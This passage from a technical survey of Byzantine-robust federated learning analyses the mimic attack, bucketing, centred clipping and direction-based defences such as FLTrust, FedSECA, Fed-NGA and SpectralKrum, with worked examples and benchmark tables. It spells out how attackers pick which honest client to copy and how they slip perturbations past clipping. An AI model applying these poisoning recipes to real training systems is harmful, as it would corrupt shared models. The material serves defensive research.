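Attackers can do harm without sending a false gradient. In the mimic attack, every Byzantine client sends an exact copy of one honest client's vector. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020) introduced the attack in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling*. They later revised the paper and replaced "Resampling" with "Bucketing" in the title. The test described near the beginning, which used rare and common digits and no attackers, comes from the revised version.

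### Failure without an attacker

The attack exploits a weakness that robust rules have even when every client is honest. Suppose 13 of 25 honest clients send +1 and the other 12 send −1. The mean is 0.04, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, which is 25 times too large. Adding clients does not help, because these rules still return +1 or −1 however close the mean is to zero. The errors partly cancel over many rounds if the signs come from minibatch noise, because the majority changes from round to round. But if the signs come from differences in data, the same 13 clients form the majority every round and the other 12 have no influence.

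The test with rare digits shows the same effect on a real model. Accuracy with the median fell from 97.7% to 80.4% when clients held different digits, while accuracy with the mean stayed at 98.8%. Each digit was about half as common as the one before it, in both the training and the test images. To make the clients differ, He and colleagues sorted the images by digit and cut them into equal shares, so about half of the clients held only the most common digit and about a quarter held only the second most common. These two digits make up 75% of the images and the first three make up 87.5%, so 80.4% is about what a model would score if it had learned two digits and part of a third.

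Enough noise can cause this failure on its own. In a similar test in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, 16 honest clients all drew from the same imbalanced data but computed each gradient from a single image. The median-based rules stopped at 75%. In the later test, clients used 32 images per gradient, which probably explains why the median did so well on identical data. Larger batches reduce noise, but they cannot help a client whose data lack most of the digits.

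### How copying tips the majority

Suppose 20 honest clients are evenly split between +1 and −1, so the honest mean is 0, and five attackers copy a client that sends +1. The server receives 15 values of +1 and 10 of −1. The median, the geometric median and Krum return +1, while the plain mean returns 0.2.

The effect is as strong in many dimensions. He and colleagues give an example in which honest clients send vectors whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 at random. If 5 of 25 clients are attackers copying one honest client, those six clients send the same value in each coordinate. The median takes whichever value at least 13 clients send, so it matches the copied client if at least seven of the other 19 agree. This happens in about 92% of coordinates. If all 25 clients were honest, the median would match any one client's vector in about 58% of coordinates.

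Krum is even more vulnerable. In this example, it scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, and the squared distance between any two different honest vectors is about $2V$. The copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, so its score is about $13 \times 2V = 26V$, compared with $36V$ for every other honest client. In simulations of this example, all three rules had larger errors than the plain mean, though the geometric median's error was slightly smaller than the other two.

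If $g_*$ is the copied gradient, the plain mean is

$$R = \bar g + \delta\,(g_* - \bar g).$$

The server is in effect training on data in which one client counts six times and each of the other 19 counts once. This distorts the model but does not exclude any client's data.

A filter cannot detect a copied vector from its direction or length, because an honest client computed the original. Exact duplicates would look suspicious, since two clients' minibatch gradients almost never coincide. However, a server that rejected all the duplicates would also reject the honest original, and attackers could add a little noise to look like several clients with similar data. The attackers must also see the honest client's vector before they send their own, which is harder to arrange. Without that access, they could get a similar effect by training honestly on data resembling that client's.

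### Choosing whom to copy

The attackers look for the direction in which honest clients disagree most. For about one pass over the data, they record the honest gradients and find the unit vector $z$ that maximises

$$\sum_t \sum_{i\ \mathrm{honest}} \langle z,\ g_i^t - \mu\rangle^2 ,$$

where $g_i^t$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$ and $\mu$ is the mean over all the recorded gradients. They then choose the client for which $\bigl|\sum_t \langle z, g_i^t\rangle\bigr|$ is largest.

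The full covariance matrix is impractical to store for a model with millions of parameters, so the attackers use Oja's method, which improves an estimate of $z$ as gradients arrive. In each round, they weight each vector $g_i^t - \mu$ by its inner product with the old estimate, then add the sum of these weighted vectors to that estimate. They only need to store vectors of the same length as the gradient.

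Implementations differ in whether the attackers later change which client they copy. In the version that He and colleagues describe for efficient use, the attackers choose again in every later round, taking the client with the largest $\langle z, g_i^t\rangle$. In *FedSECA* (2024), they keep the same client for the rest of training. Some papers use the name for a different attack. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), "mimic" clients behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send $-2\bar g$, which is inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 2$.

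This way of choosing a target does not necessarily do the most harm in a single round. In the nine-client example, the honest values $B$ were −0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The client at 0.9 has the largest projection. If three attackers copy it, Krum returns 0.9, the median 0.7 and the mean 0.44, which are all too large but have the right sign. Copying the client at −0.5 would reverse the sign of all three results. Min-Max and Min-Sum chose that same value, so in this example they amounted to copying an honest client. The mimic attack relies more on repeatedly favouring the same data than on reversing any one step.

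### The attack on label-sorted digits

He et al. tested the attack over 600 training rounds with 5 Byzantine clients among 25, this time with all digits equally common. For the heterogeneous setting, they again sorted the images by digit before dividing them, so each honest client held only one or two digits. Krum's accuracy fell from 90.4% on identical data to 37.3% on heterogeneous data, and the median's fell from 90.8% to 64.3%. The plain mean stayed near 93% in both settings.

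If Krum had selected the same client throughout, the model would have learned only one or two digits and scored 10 to 20%. It scored 37.3%, so the selected client probably changed during training, perhaps because the attackers changed their target.

An earlier experiment tested the even split. Four of the eight honest clients shared one dataset and the other four shared another, and the Byzantine clients copied a client from the first group. The accuracy of the median and the geometric median fell to around 50%, as one would expect if the model learned only the first group's data. The server computed the geometric median by successive approximation. In a related test with ten clients, the geometric median was more vulnerable after eight steps than after one, because a more accurate approximation follows the majority more closely.

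When attackers with typical data flip the signs of their gradients, they shift the plain mean by $-2\delta\bar g$ on average, whereas copying shifts it by $\delta(g_* - \bar g)$. If all honest clients have the same gradient, copying does nothing, while flipping has its full effect. Near the end of training, $\bar g$ approaches zero, and so does the shift from flipping. The shift from copying remains as long as differences in the clients' data keep their gradients different. Momentum should help little against copying, because it averages out noise, and the copied client's data do not change.

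### Bucketing

The revised paper proposes a defence called bucketing. In each round, the server shuffles the received vectors, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between the averages of two attacker-free groups is $1/s$ times that between two honest vectors. But one attacker can contaminate a whole group, so the Byzantine share can rise from $\delta$ to as much as $s\delta$. With 25 clients and $s = 2$, there are 13 groups, one of them a single client. Five attackers can contaminate five groups, which raises the Byzantine share from 20% to 38%.

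The trade is worthwhile in the example with 15 values of +1 and 10 of −1. About half the pairs contain one of each and average to 0. The median of the 13 group averages is 0, the mean of the honest values, in about 98% of rounds, whereas the median without bucketing is always +1.

On the label-sorted digits, setting $s = 2$ raised Krum's accuracy under the mimic attack from 37.3% to 53.2% and the median's from 64.3% to 78.6%. The geometric median reached 91.2%, close to the plain mean's accuracy.

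Krum's poor result fits the theory. He and colleagues proved that the squared error of each of the three rules after bucketing is at most a constant times the Byzantine share $\delta$ times the honest spread, so it goes to zero as $\delta$ does. But for Krum, the proof requires the share after bucketing to stay below a quarter. The test's share of 38% exceeds that limit, but is below the limit of one half for the median and the geometric median. The median's constant also grows with the number of parameters, which makes its guarantee very weak for a neural network.

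Bucketing also makes Krum's choices more even. In a test with 20 clients, two of which trained on flipped labels, Krum without bucketing selected a Byzantine client almost every time. With groups of two or three, it selected the honest clients much more evenly. Bucketing reduces the spread only on average, so a particular shuffle may not reduce it.

The first version of the method, called resampling, used each vector up to $s$ times and formed $n$ averages instead of $n/s$. Training converged at almost the same rate with $n/s$ averages, so the authors switched to that version, which takes less computation. They found $s = 2$ sufficient in practice. Larger groups reduce the spread further, but the server can use them only if attackers are rare enough. At $\delta = 0.2$, attackers could corrupt a majority of the averages if the server used groups of three.

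Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, found that the benefit disappears as the number of attackers grows. The table gives MNIST accuracy at $\alpha = 0.3$, averaged over the course of training, four robust rules and five attacks, including the mimic attack.

| Byzantine clients | Without bucketing | With bucketing |
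|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 84.6% | 89.6% |
| 6 | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 8 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The last two rows are identical, probably because any group larger than one would have let the attackers contaminate at least half the groups. A group of one leaves the vectors unchanged.

### Other attacks on the same data

He and colleagues also tested bit flipping, their name for sign-flipping, on label-sorted MNIST with 5 Byzantine clients among 25. They ran inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ALIE with $z \approx 0.25$. ALIE's shift, $z$, is small because the five attackers need eight honest clients to form a majority.

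The paper gives these results as training curves rather than final accuracies. Overall, it found that bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack. ALIE and inner-product manipulation were both much stronger than on identical data, and momentum without bucketing was not enough against ALIE.

### Centred clipping and its radius

Centred clipping was the robust rule least affected by heterogeneity in these experiments. It matched the mean when there were no attackers and stayed close to the mean under the mimic attack. Unlike Krum, it discards no client, and unlike the median, it lets vectors on opposite sides of the centre offset each other according to their size. Its performance depends on the radius $\tau$. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) explains that the rule approaches the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the geometric median when $\tau$ is very small.

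In the example with 15 values of +1 and 10 of −1, suppose the clients send the same values every round and the server starts from $v = 0$, clips once per round and uses each result as the next $v$. With $\tau = 1.2$ or more, the aggregate goes to 0.2 and stays there, as it would with the plain mean. With $\tau = 0.1$, the aggregate rises by only 0.02 per round but eventually settles at 0.93. A small radius limits how far attackers can move the centre in one round, but they can still move it gradually.

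In the original tests, on identically distributed CIFAR-10 data, accuracy was stable for clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, found that this stability did not hold on heterogeneous data. In their tests with 25 clients at $\alpha = 1$, using a radius of $\tau = 0.1$ and momentum of 0.99, centred clipping could not match the other rules on MNIST even without an attacker, and with momentum it failed to converge on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the small radius and the small weight on each new gradient make learning too slow. Radii of 10 or more made training prone to diverge.

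That upper range includes the setting He and colleagues recommend. They set $\tau = 10/(1-\beta)$, but their momentum adds up gradients without multiplying each new one by $1-\beta$, so their vectors are longer by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$. In the units Özfatura and colleagues use, this radius is 10. The two groups trained different networks, and He and colleagues used only MNIST, so both findings may be right. But a server that must fix $\tau$ before training has no general value to rely on, and even the recommended scaling failed under label flipping at $\beta = 0.99$.

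The right radius is hard to choose because it depends on the spread of the honest vectors, which the server does not know and which changes during training. Krum and the medians have no radius to set. Lie He and colleagues call finding a provable method for adapting the radius "a very important open problem". *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) offers a practical method for clients that exchange models without a server. Each client ignores the neighbours whose models are furthest from its own, as many as could be Byzantine, and sets its radius from the distances to the rest. This radius is usually somewhat smaller than the theory recommends, which slows training slightly.

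Attackers can also exploit the centre $v$, the previous aggregate, which they can work out from how the model changed if they know the learning rate. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack in which malicious clients send $v$ plus a vector of length 1 roughly at right angles to it. A server with $\tau = 1$ does not clip this, because clipping depends only on how far a vector is from $v$, not on its direction. Since $v$ changes slowly under momentum, the perturbations point in similar directions and accumulate. On identically distributed CIFAR-10 data with $\beta = 0.99$, the attack reduced accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35%.

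## Defences that check the direction of each gradient

Centred clipping limits how strongly a client can pull the aggregate, whichever way it pulls. Several other defences examine the direction itself, usually through the cosine of the angle between a client's vector $x_i$ and some reference vector $r$:

$$\cos(x_i, r) = \frac{\langle x_i, r\rangle}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert} .$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Flipping one vector reverses the sign of the cosine, but enlarging it leaves the cosine unchanged. If honest gradients always had positive cosines, a server could stop sign-flipping by rejecting every vector with a negative cosine.

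### An honest gradient can point the wrong way

Suppose three honest clients have the gradients $(4, 1)$, $(1, 4)$ and $(-3, 0)$, whose mean is about $(0.67, 1.67)$. The third client's gradient has a cosine of −0.37 with the mean, so a server that uses the mean as its reference rejects this client. If the client had sent the flipped vector $(3, 0)$, its cosine with that same mean would have been +0.37 and the server would have accepted it.

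Without the third client, the average is $(2.5, 2.5)$, almost four times too large in the first coordinate. With the flipped vector, it is $(2.67, 1.67)$. Both averages still have a positive inner product with the honest mean, so a single small step reduces the loss, but repeating the error over many rounds causes damage.

The fraction of honest gradients that fail the test depends on how widely they spread along the direction of $\bar g$. If they are normally distributed along it with standard deviation $s$, a fraction $\Phi(-\lVert\bar g\rVert/s)$ have negative cosines. This is 2% when $s$ is half the length of $\bar g$, 16% when the two are equal and 42% when $s$ is five times the length. The same fraction of flipped gradients passes the test if the attackers' data are typical. As $\bar g$ shrinks late in training, the test becomes little better than random guessing.

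ALIE can pass more easily than honest clients do. Its shift has length $z\sqrt V$. If the shift is at right angles to $\bar g$, the false vector's cosine with $\bar g$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + z^2 V/\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}} ,$$

and a typical honest gradient has the cosine this formula gives for $z = 1$. For any smaller $z$, the attackers' vectors are better aligned with $\bar g$ than most honest ones.

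### A trusted reference

A real server does not know $\bar g$, so it needs another reference. FLTrust takes one from a small, clean dataset that the server holds itself. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes its own update $g_0$ on the trusted data.
2. It gives client $i$ the weight $w_i = \max(0, \cos(x_i, g_0))$, so negative cosines count for nothing.
3. It rescales every client's vector to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average.

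If $g_0$ equalled the mean in the example, the weights would be 0.59, 0.99 and 0, and the aggregate would be $(0.92, 1.26)$. If the third client flipped its gradient, its weight would be 0.37 and the aggregate would be $(1.09, 1.02)$. Like the simple filter, FLTrust therefore excludes the third client's honest gradient and accepts the flipped one, but the rescaling limits the harm, and both aggregates have a cosine above 0.9 with the honest mean.

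FLTrust gives zero weight to flipped vectors of any length when clients have similar data. Vectors with a modest positive cosine are harder to defend against. In the MNIST tests by Mouri and colleagues, Min-Max did slightly more damage to FLTrust than any other attack tested.

FLTrust depends on trusted data that represent the clients as a whole. If the data lack some classes, FLTrust may give no weight to the clients that hold those classes. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) add in *SpectralKrum* that a server coordinating phones often has no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the privacy that motivates federated learning.

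### Counting signs and electing them

SignGuard needs no trusted data. The server calculates what share of the entries in each client's gradient is positive, negative or zero, and groups the clients by these shares. It then averages the gradients in the largest group, leaving out any with an unusual length. This assumes that honest clients have similar shares and form the largest group.

Sign-flipping swaps the shares of positive and negative entries in a gradient, so SignGuard can detect it only if the two shares differ noticeably. If a gradient has 480 positive and 520 negative entries, an attacker can flip every entry except 40 negative ones and keep both counts and the vector's length the same. SignGuard cannot distinguish the result from the original, although 96% of its entries have the wrong sign. Among the established attacks that Mouri and colleagues tried on SignGuard, Min-Max did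 the most damage.

Comparing signs coordinate by coordinate closes this gap. The rule in *FedSECA* does so as follows:

1. For each pair of clients, the server computes the sign concordance $\omega(x_i, x_j) = \frac1d\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}[x_i]_k\,\mathrm{sgn}[x_j]_k$. It is positive if the two vectors agree in sign more often than they disagree.
2. Client $i$ receives the voting weight $\rho_i = \max\bigl(0, \frac1n\sum_j \mathrm{sgn}\,\omega(x_i, x_j)\bigr)$, which is zero for a client that disagrees with at least half of all clients.
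3. In each coordinate $k$, the server elects the sign of $\sum_i \rho_i\,\mathrm{sgn}[x_i]_k$.
4. It shortens vectors longer than the median length, reduces entries larger than the median size in their coordinate, and keeps only the largest tenth of each client's entries.
5. It averages the remaining entries that agree with the elected sign. It can also add momentum from earlier rounds.

A few large entries dominate a cosine, whereas every entry counts equally in the concordance. If the honest gradient is $(10, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, the false vector $(10, -1, -1, -1, -1)$ has a cosine of 0.92 with it but a concordance of −0.6. The false vector $(-10, 1, 1, 1, 1)$ has a cosine of −0.92 but a concordance of 0.6, so a defence that uses only one of the measures would miss one of these vectors.

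If all clients have the same data and a minority flips its gradients, each honest client gets the voting weight $1 - 2\delta$ and the attackers get zero. Clients with unusual data can also get zero weight, as the third client does in the three-gradient example. The aggregate in that example, before the reductions in step 4, is $(2.5, 2.5)$, the same as under the cosine filter. If the third client flips its gradient, all three clients get full weight.

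Averaging only the entries with the chosen sign also exaggerates the step. If honest values in a coordinate follow a normal distribution around zero, the correct average is zero, but the positive values average 0.8 standard deviations and the negative ones −0.8. When the spread comes from differences in client data, the same sign may be chosen every round.

### FedSECA's comparison with ten other rules

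*FedSECA* tests its rule, ten other robust rules and the plain mean under seven attacks on three image datasets, with two Byzantine clients in each case. The CIFAR-10 test used five clients, a split at $\alpha = 1$ and a model trained from scratch. Training started from pretrained models for the other two datasets, which were EuroSAT, satellite images divided by region among seven clients, and FedISIC, images of skin lesions from six hospitals.

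No attack in the comparison is called sign-flipping, but the closest is inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon \approx 1.3$. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. The unweighted sign vote is adapted from TIES-Merging, a method for merging separately trained models.

| Rule | No attack | Inner-product manipulation | ALIE | Min-Max |
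|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Krum | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Geometric median | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Centred clipping | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Unweighted sign vote | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| FedSECA | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

On CIFAR-10, each of the ten other robust rules fell to 0.02 under at least one attack, while FedSECA never fell below 0.72. On EuroSAT, FedSECA scored at least 0.94 under every attack.

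Without voting weights, two attackers among five clients can win a coordinate if just one honest client votes the same way. Giving all clients an equal vote in FedSECA lowered its score under inner-product manipulation from 0.82 to 0.02. ALIE is harder for the vote to handle, because its vectors agree with honest ones in most coordinates and so receive normal voting weights. FedSECA counters ALIE by removing small entries in step 4. When the server kept all entries, the score under ALIE fell from 0.72 to 0.02.

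FedSECA loses some accuracy when nobody attacks, scoring 0.51 on FedISIC compared with 0.77 for the plain mean. Even under inner-product manipulation, the mean scored slightly higher on FedISIC, at 0.53 compared with 0.46 for FedSECA. That attack was comparatively weak on FedISIC, because two attackers among six clients at $\varepsilon = 1.3$ leave the mean with 23% of the honest gradient. The mean keeps 8% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on EuroSAT, where it scored 0.90. Starting from pretrained models probably helped the mean as well.

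The paper attributes FedSECA's weak FedISIC results to the removal of small gradient entries that help separate similar classes. It also warns that under extreme heterogeneity every client's voting weight may be zero, leaving only the server's momentum to update the model. The pairwise comparisons make the rule slow with many clients. With 256 clients, one aggregation took more than two hours on ordinary processors, compared with 12 seconds for the mean.

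### Normalising every gradient

Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Federated Learning Against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, reject no client at all. Their rule, Fed-NGA, divides each vector by its length and averages the results. With equal weights,

$$R = \frac1n\sum_i \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert} .$$

An enlarged flip gains nothing, because the factor $c$ cancels:

$$\frac{-c\,g_i}{\lVert c\,g_i\rVert} = -\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert} .$$

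If all clients have the same gradient, then $R = (1-2\delta)\,\bar g/\lVert\bar g\rVert$ for every positive $c$. With 30% of clients Byzantine, the step is 40% of its unattacked length whether $c$ is 1 or 1,000. Under plain averaging, any $c$ above about 2.3 would reverse the step. Unscaled flips ($c = 1$) shorten the step by the same proportion under either rule. Normalising also lengthens short vectors, so $-0.1\,\bar g$ does as much harm as $-\bar g$.

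When clients' data differ, inner-product manipulation is more dangerous to Fed-NGA than sign-flipping. Let $C$ be the average cosine between the honest gradients and $\bar g$. Attackers that flip typical gradients have an average cosine of $-C$, while attackers that all send $-\varepsilon\bar g$ have a cosine of exactly −1. The part of $R$ that lies along $\bar g$ is then

$$(1-2\delta)\,C \quad\text{under sign-flipping, and}\quad (1-\delta)\,C - \delta \quad\text{under inner-product manipulation.}$$

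For $\delta = 0.4$ and $C = 0.5$, these are 0.1 and −0.1, so only inner-product manipulation reverses the step.

In the three-gradient example, Fed-NGA returns $(0.07, 0.40)$, which has a cosine of 0.98 with the honest mean because the aggregate still includes the unusual client's gradient. If that client flips its gradient, the aggregate becomes $(0.74, 0.40)$ and the cosine falls to 0.77.

### When Fed-NGA converges

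Zuo and colleagues prove two convergence theorems, both for smooth loss functions, a Byzantine share below one half and suitably shrinking learning rates. The first assumes that every client's exact gradient is within a distance $D$ of the overall gradient, and that minibatch noise moves it by at most $E$ on average. The theorem contains a constant that can take a range of values. With the best choice, the average length of the overall gradient eventually falls to at most

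$$\frac{8(1-\delta)}{(1-2\delta)^2}\,(D+E) .$$

This is $35(D+E)$ at a Byzantine share of 0.3 and $120(D+E)$ at 0.4, so the guarantee is weak when clients differ.

According to the second theorem, the average length of the gradient goes to zero. For clients that use all their data, its condition is that every client's cosine with the overall gradient must exceed

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} ,$$

or 0.25, 0.43 and 0.67 for Byzantine shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Minibatch noise makes the requirement stricter. The client with a cosine of −0.37 would violate it at any share.

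The conditions for this result are demanding when client data differ, although Zuo and colleagues call them mild. If every client's cosine stays above some positive number $c$, the overall gradient is at least $c$ times the average length of the clients' gradients, so when the overall gradient reaches zero, every client's gradient must be zero too. The shared model must then fit each client's data as well as a model trained on those data alone would, at least locally. Zuo and colleagues expect the condition to hold more often early in training, when gradients are long, and rely on the first theorem near convergence.

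### Fed-NGA's results under heterogeneity

The table gives the highest accuracy, in per cent, reached during training on CIFAR-10 with a split at $\alpha = 0.6$ and 30% of clients Byzantine. In the same-value attack, every entry of the false vector is the same number.

| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Inner-product manipulation | ALIE | Same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NGA | 54.48 | 51.16 | 51.16 | 51.82 | 29.16 |
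| Mean | 49.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Median | 39.98 | 38.87 | 14.19 | 39.75 | 10.70 |
| Krum | 40.76 | 39.67 | 14.02 | 39.96 | 10.11 |
| Geometric median | 48.41 | 47.89 | 10.47 | 47.90 | 28.81 |
| Centred clipping | 48.59 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 47.79 | 10.00 |

Fed-NGA had the highest accuracy in every column, but the results may not distinguish sign-flipping from inner-product manipulation. Fed-NGA and centred clipping each have the same accuracy and running time under both attacks, to every printed digit, so the paper may list the same runs under both names.

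Normalising gradients does not make flipped ones harmless. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, with 20% of clients Byzantine, sign-flipping lowered Fed-NGA's accuracy from 56.95% to 45.38% and inner-product manipulation lowered it to 45.23%, while ALIE lowered it only to 55.82%.

The same-value attack did the most damage to Fed-NGA on CIFAR-10, probably because the false vectors point in the same direction every round. When client data differ, honest unit vectors partly cancel, which gives the false vectors more influence on the average. At $\delta = 0.3$, the model settles only where the average honest unit vector points opposite to the false vectors and has length 0.43.

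Fed-NGA nevertheless withstood this attack better than other rules as heterogeneity increased. On MNIST with 40% of clients Byzantine, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced Fed-NGA's accuracy from 83.4% to 80.4%, while the median's fell from 81.8% to 50.9% and the geometric median's from 81.0% to 19.3%. Under sign-flipping, the same change lowered Fed-NGA's accuracy only from 97.6% to 96.8%, and the median did about as well.

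### Learning the weights during training

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, combine direction with a second signal, the loss each client reports. Their method, FedLAW, chooses the model and the clients' weights together to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap, and only a set number may differ from zero. Each round has four steps:

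1. The clients send their gradients $g_i$, and the server takes a trial step using the current weights.
2. The clients return their losses and new gradients at the trial model.
3. The server scores each client by $w_i + \eta\,(\gamma\langle g_i, \tilde g\rangle - \ell_i)$, where $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of the new gradients and $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change.
4. It keeps the clients with the highest scores, adjusts their weights to satisfy the constraints and repeats the step from the original model.

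A flipped gradient lowers the inner product in step 3 even if the attacker reports an ordinary loss. Parsa and colleagues also tested a version that scored clients on losses alone, and it took longer to exclude sign-flipping clients. But the inner product has the same weakness as a cosine. In the three-gradient example, with equal weights and a very small trial step, the inner product is about 4.3 for the first client, 7.3 for the second and −2 for the third. If the third client flips both gradients it sends, $\tilde g$ also changes, and the three values become about 12.3, 9.3 and 8. The third client's value is still the lowest, but flipping has made it positive and brought it close to the second client's.

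The resilience theorem assumes that no false gradient is longer than the longest honest one, which the server tries to ensure by clipping. An attacker can also compensate for a bad direction by reporting a loss slightly lower than the true one. Parsa and colleagues accept that such a client may receive more weight for a round. The cap limits its influence, and they argue that its larger weight makes the misalignment easier to detect in the next round.

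Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients. In the more heterogeneous setting, about 90% of each client's data came from one class. With 40% of clients flipping the signs of their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.24% for the best alternative, while centred clipping and the geometric median diverged. Its lead was larger under label flipping in the less heterogeneous setting, where it reached 70.5% and Bulyan reached 62.2%. Against ALIE, it only matched the strongest alternatives. FedLAW also needs two exchanges with the clients in each round, although Parsa and colleagues found that faster convergence could make up for much of this extra communication.

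### Comparing updates with past training

SpectralKrum checks whether a client's vector resembles the directions in which the model has recently moved. Tripathi and colleagues observe that successive aggregates lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. The server estimates this subspace from the last 50 aggregates, leaving out the longest and shortest. It projects the clients' vectors onto the subspace and uses Krum's scores there to select $n-f-2$ clients. It then discards any selected vector with an unusually long component outside the subspace, and averages the rest.

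Because $x_i$ and $-x_i$ have components of equal length outside the subspace, the final check cannot detect sign-flipping, and only the Krum scores can distinguish the two vectors.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, drawing ten of 100 clients each round. The table gives the accuracy with two attackers, as a percentage averaged over all training rounds. The paper's "min-max" attack subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the honest mean, so it has the same form as ALIE. In adaptive steering, the attackers estimate the subspace and keep most of their false vector inside it. DnC-PMF is an older rule that checks for unusual vectors along the main directions of variation in the current round.

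| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Min-max | Label flipping | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 39.0 | 49.7 |
| MultiKrum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| DnC-PMF | 51.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 39.6 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 26.4 |

SpectralKrum and MultiKrum both withstood sign-flipping, but SpectralKrum took 1,312 milliseconds per round and MultiKrum took 8. Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matches or exceeds DnC-PMF against adaptive steering and against an attack that slowly shifts the stored subspace, but in their results it performed slightly worse than DnC-PMF in both cases.

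The SpectralKrum paper acknowledges that the method does not handle every attack. Under label flipping and min-max, false vectors can stay inside the subspace, so the final check does not detect them, and simpler rules such as the geometric median did better. Backdoor attacks are also hard to detect because their gradients resemble those of ordinary training, and SpectralKrum reduced their success without eliminating it.

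## Five attacks on the same defences: which does most damage to which

In the SpectralKrum tests, adaptive steering did more damage to the geometric median than any other attack in the table but barely affected MultiKrum. An attack's ranking therefore depends on the defence, and "the worst attack" may mean different things in different papers.

### Three meanings of "worst"

The strongest attack on average is the one that leaves the lowest mean accuracy across a set of defences. The worst attack for a defence is the tested attack that leaves it with the lowest accuracy. The worst case for a defence covers anything Byzantine clients could send, including vectors no researcher has thought of.

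An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule would want the attack that is strongest on average across rules, while one who knows it would choose the attack that damages that rule most. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and only a proof can bound that, because no experiment can try every vector.

### Four plain rules under five attacks

*Fixing by Mixing* has the clearest comparison under strong heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, at $\alpha = 0.1$. The honest clients used minibatches of 25 images and sent momentum with $\beta = 0.9$. Without Byzantine clients, plain averaging reached 98.0%. The table gives accuracy in per cent over five random seeds, with the lowest figure for each rule in bold. The last row is the average over the four rules, calculated from the rows above.

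| Rule | Sign-flipping | IPM, tuned | Label flipping | ALIE, tuned | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51.2 ± 6.1 | 10.3 ± 0.6 | 12.8 ± 6.3 | **10.2 ± 0.6** | 86.8 ± 7.0 |
| Median | 28.0 ± 10.0 | **19.5 ± 11.0** | 33.3 ± 17.0 | 68.7 ± 7.0 | 64.0 ± 12.8 |
| Geometric median | **57.9 ± 10.4** | 65.6 ± 12.2 | 93.9 ± 3.7 | 92.0 ± 4.4 | 96.9 ± 1.6 |
| Trimmed mean | **27.5 ± 8.8** | 70.0 ± 16.6 | 36.9 ± 21.4 | 76.2 ± 7.7 | 89.8 ± 2.8 |
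| Average | 41.1 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 61.8 | 84.4 |

Sign-flipping does the most damage on average, by a narrow margin, but against Krum only the mimic attack does less. ALIE ranks fourth on average but prevents a model trained with Krum from learning anything.

In this version of sign-flipping, every attacker sends $-\bar g$, the negated honest mean, instead of negating its own gradient. This is inner-product manipulation, which the paper calls Fall of Empires (FOE), with $\varepsilon = 1$. In the tuned attacks, the attackers search in every round for the value of $\varepsilon$ (for FOE) or the number of standard deviations (for ALIE) that moves the aggregate furthest from $\bar g$.

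The first three averages are too close to rank. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the runs were independent, each of these averages has a standard error of two to three points. The averages also depend on which rules are included. Without the trimmed mean, inner-product manipulation would average 31.8% and sign-flipping 45.7%.

Each run's score is its highest test accuracy in 800 rounds, so a model that reached 90% and then collapsed would still score 90%. A real server could recover that model only if it had clean data to test on. This measure favours the defences, but even so Krum scored only 10%, which means the model never did better than guessing.

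### How far four attackers can move each rule

A rough calculation explains much of the table. Suppose the honest vectors are all about equally far apart and the four attackers send the same false vector. Each attacker's Krum score then contains three zero distances to the other attackers and eight distances to honest clients. Krum therefore selects the false vector if its squared distance from $\bar g$ is less than about $2V$, which lets the attackers move the aggregate by up to about $1.4\sqrt V$.

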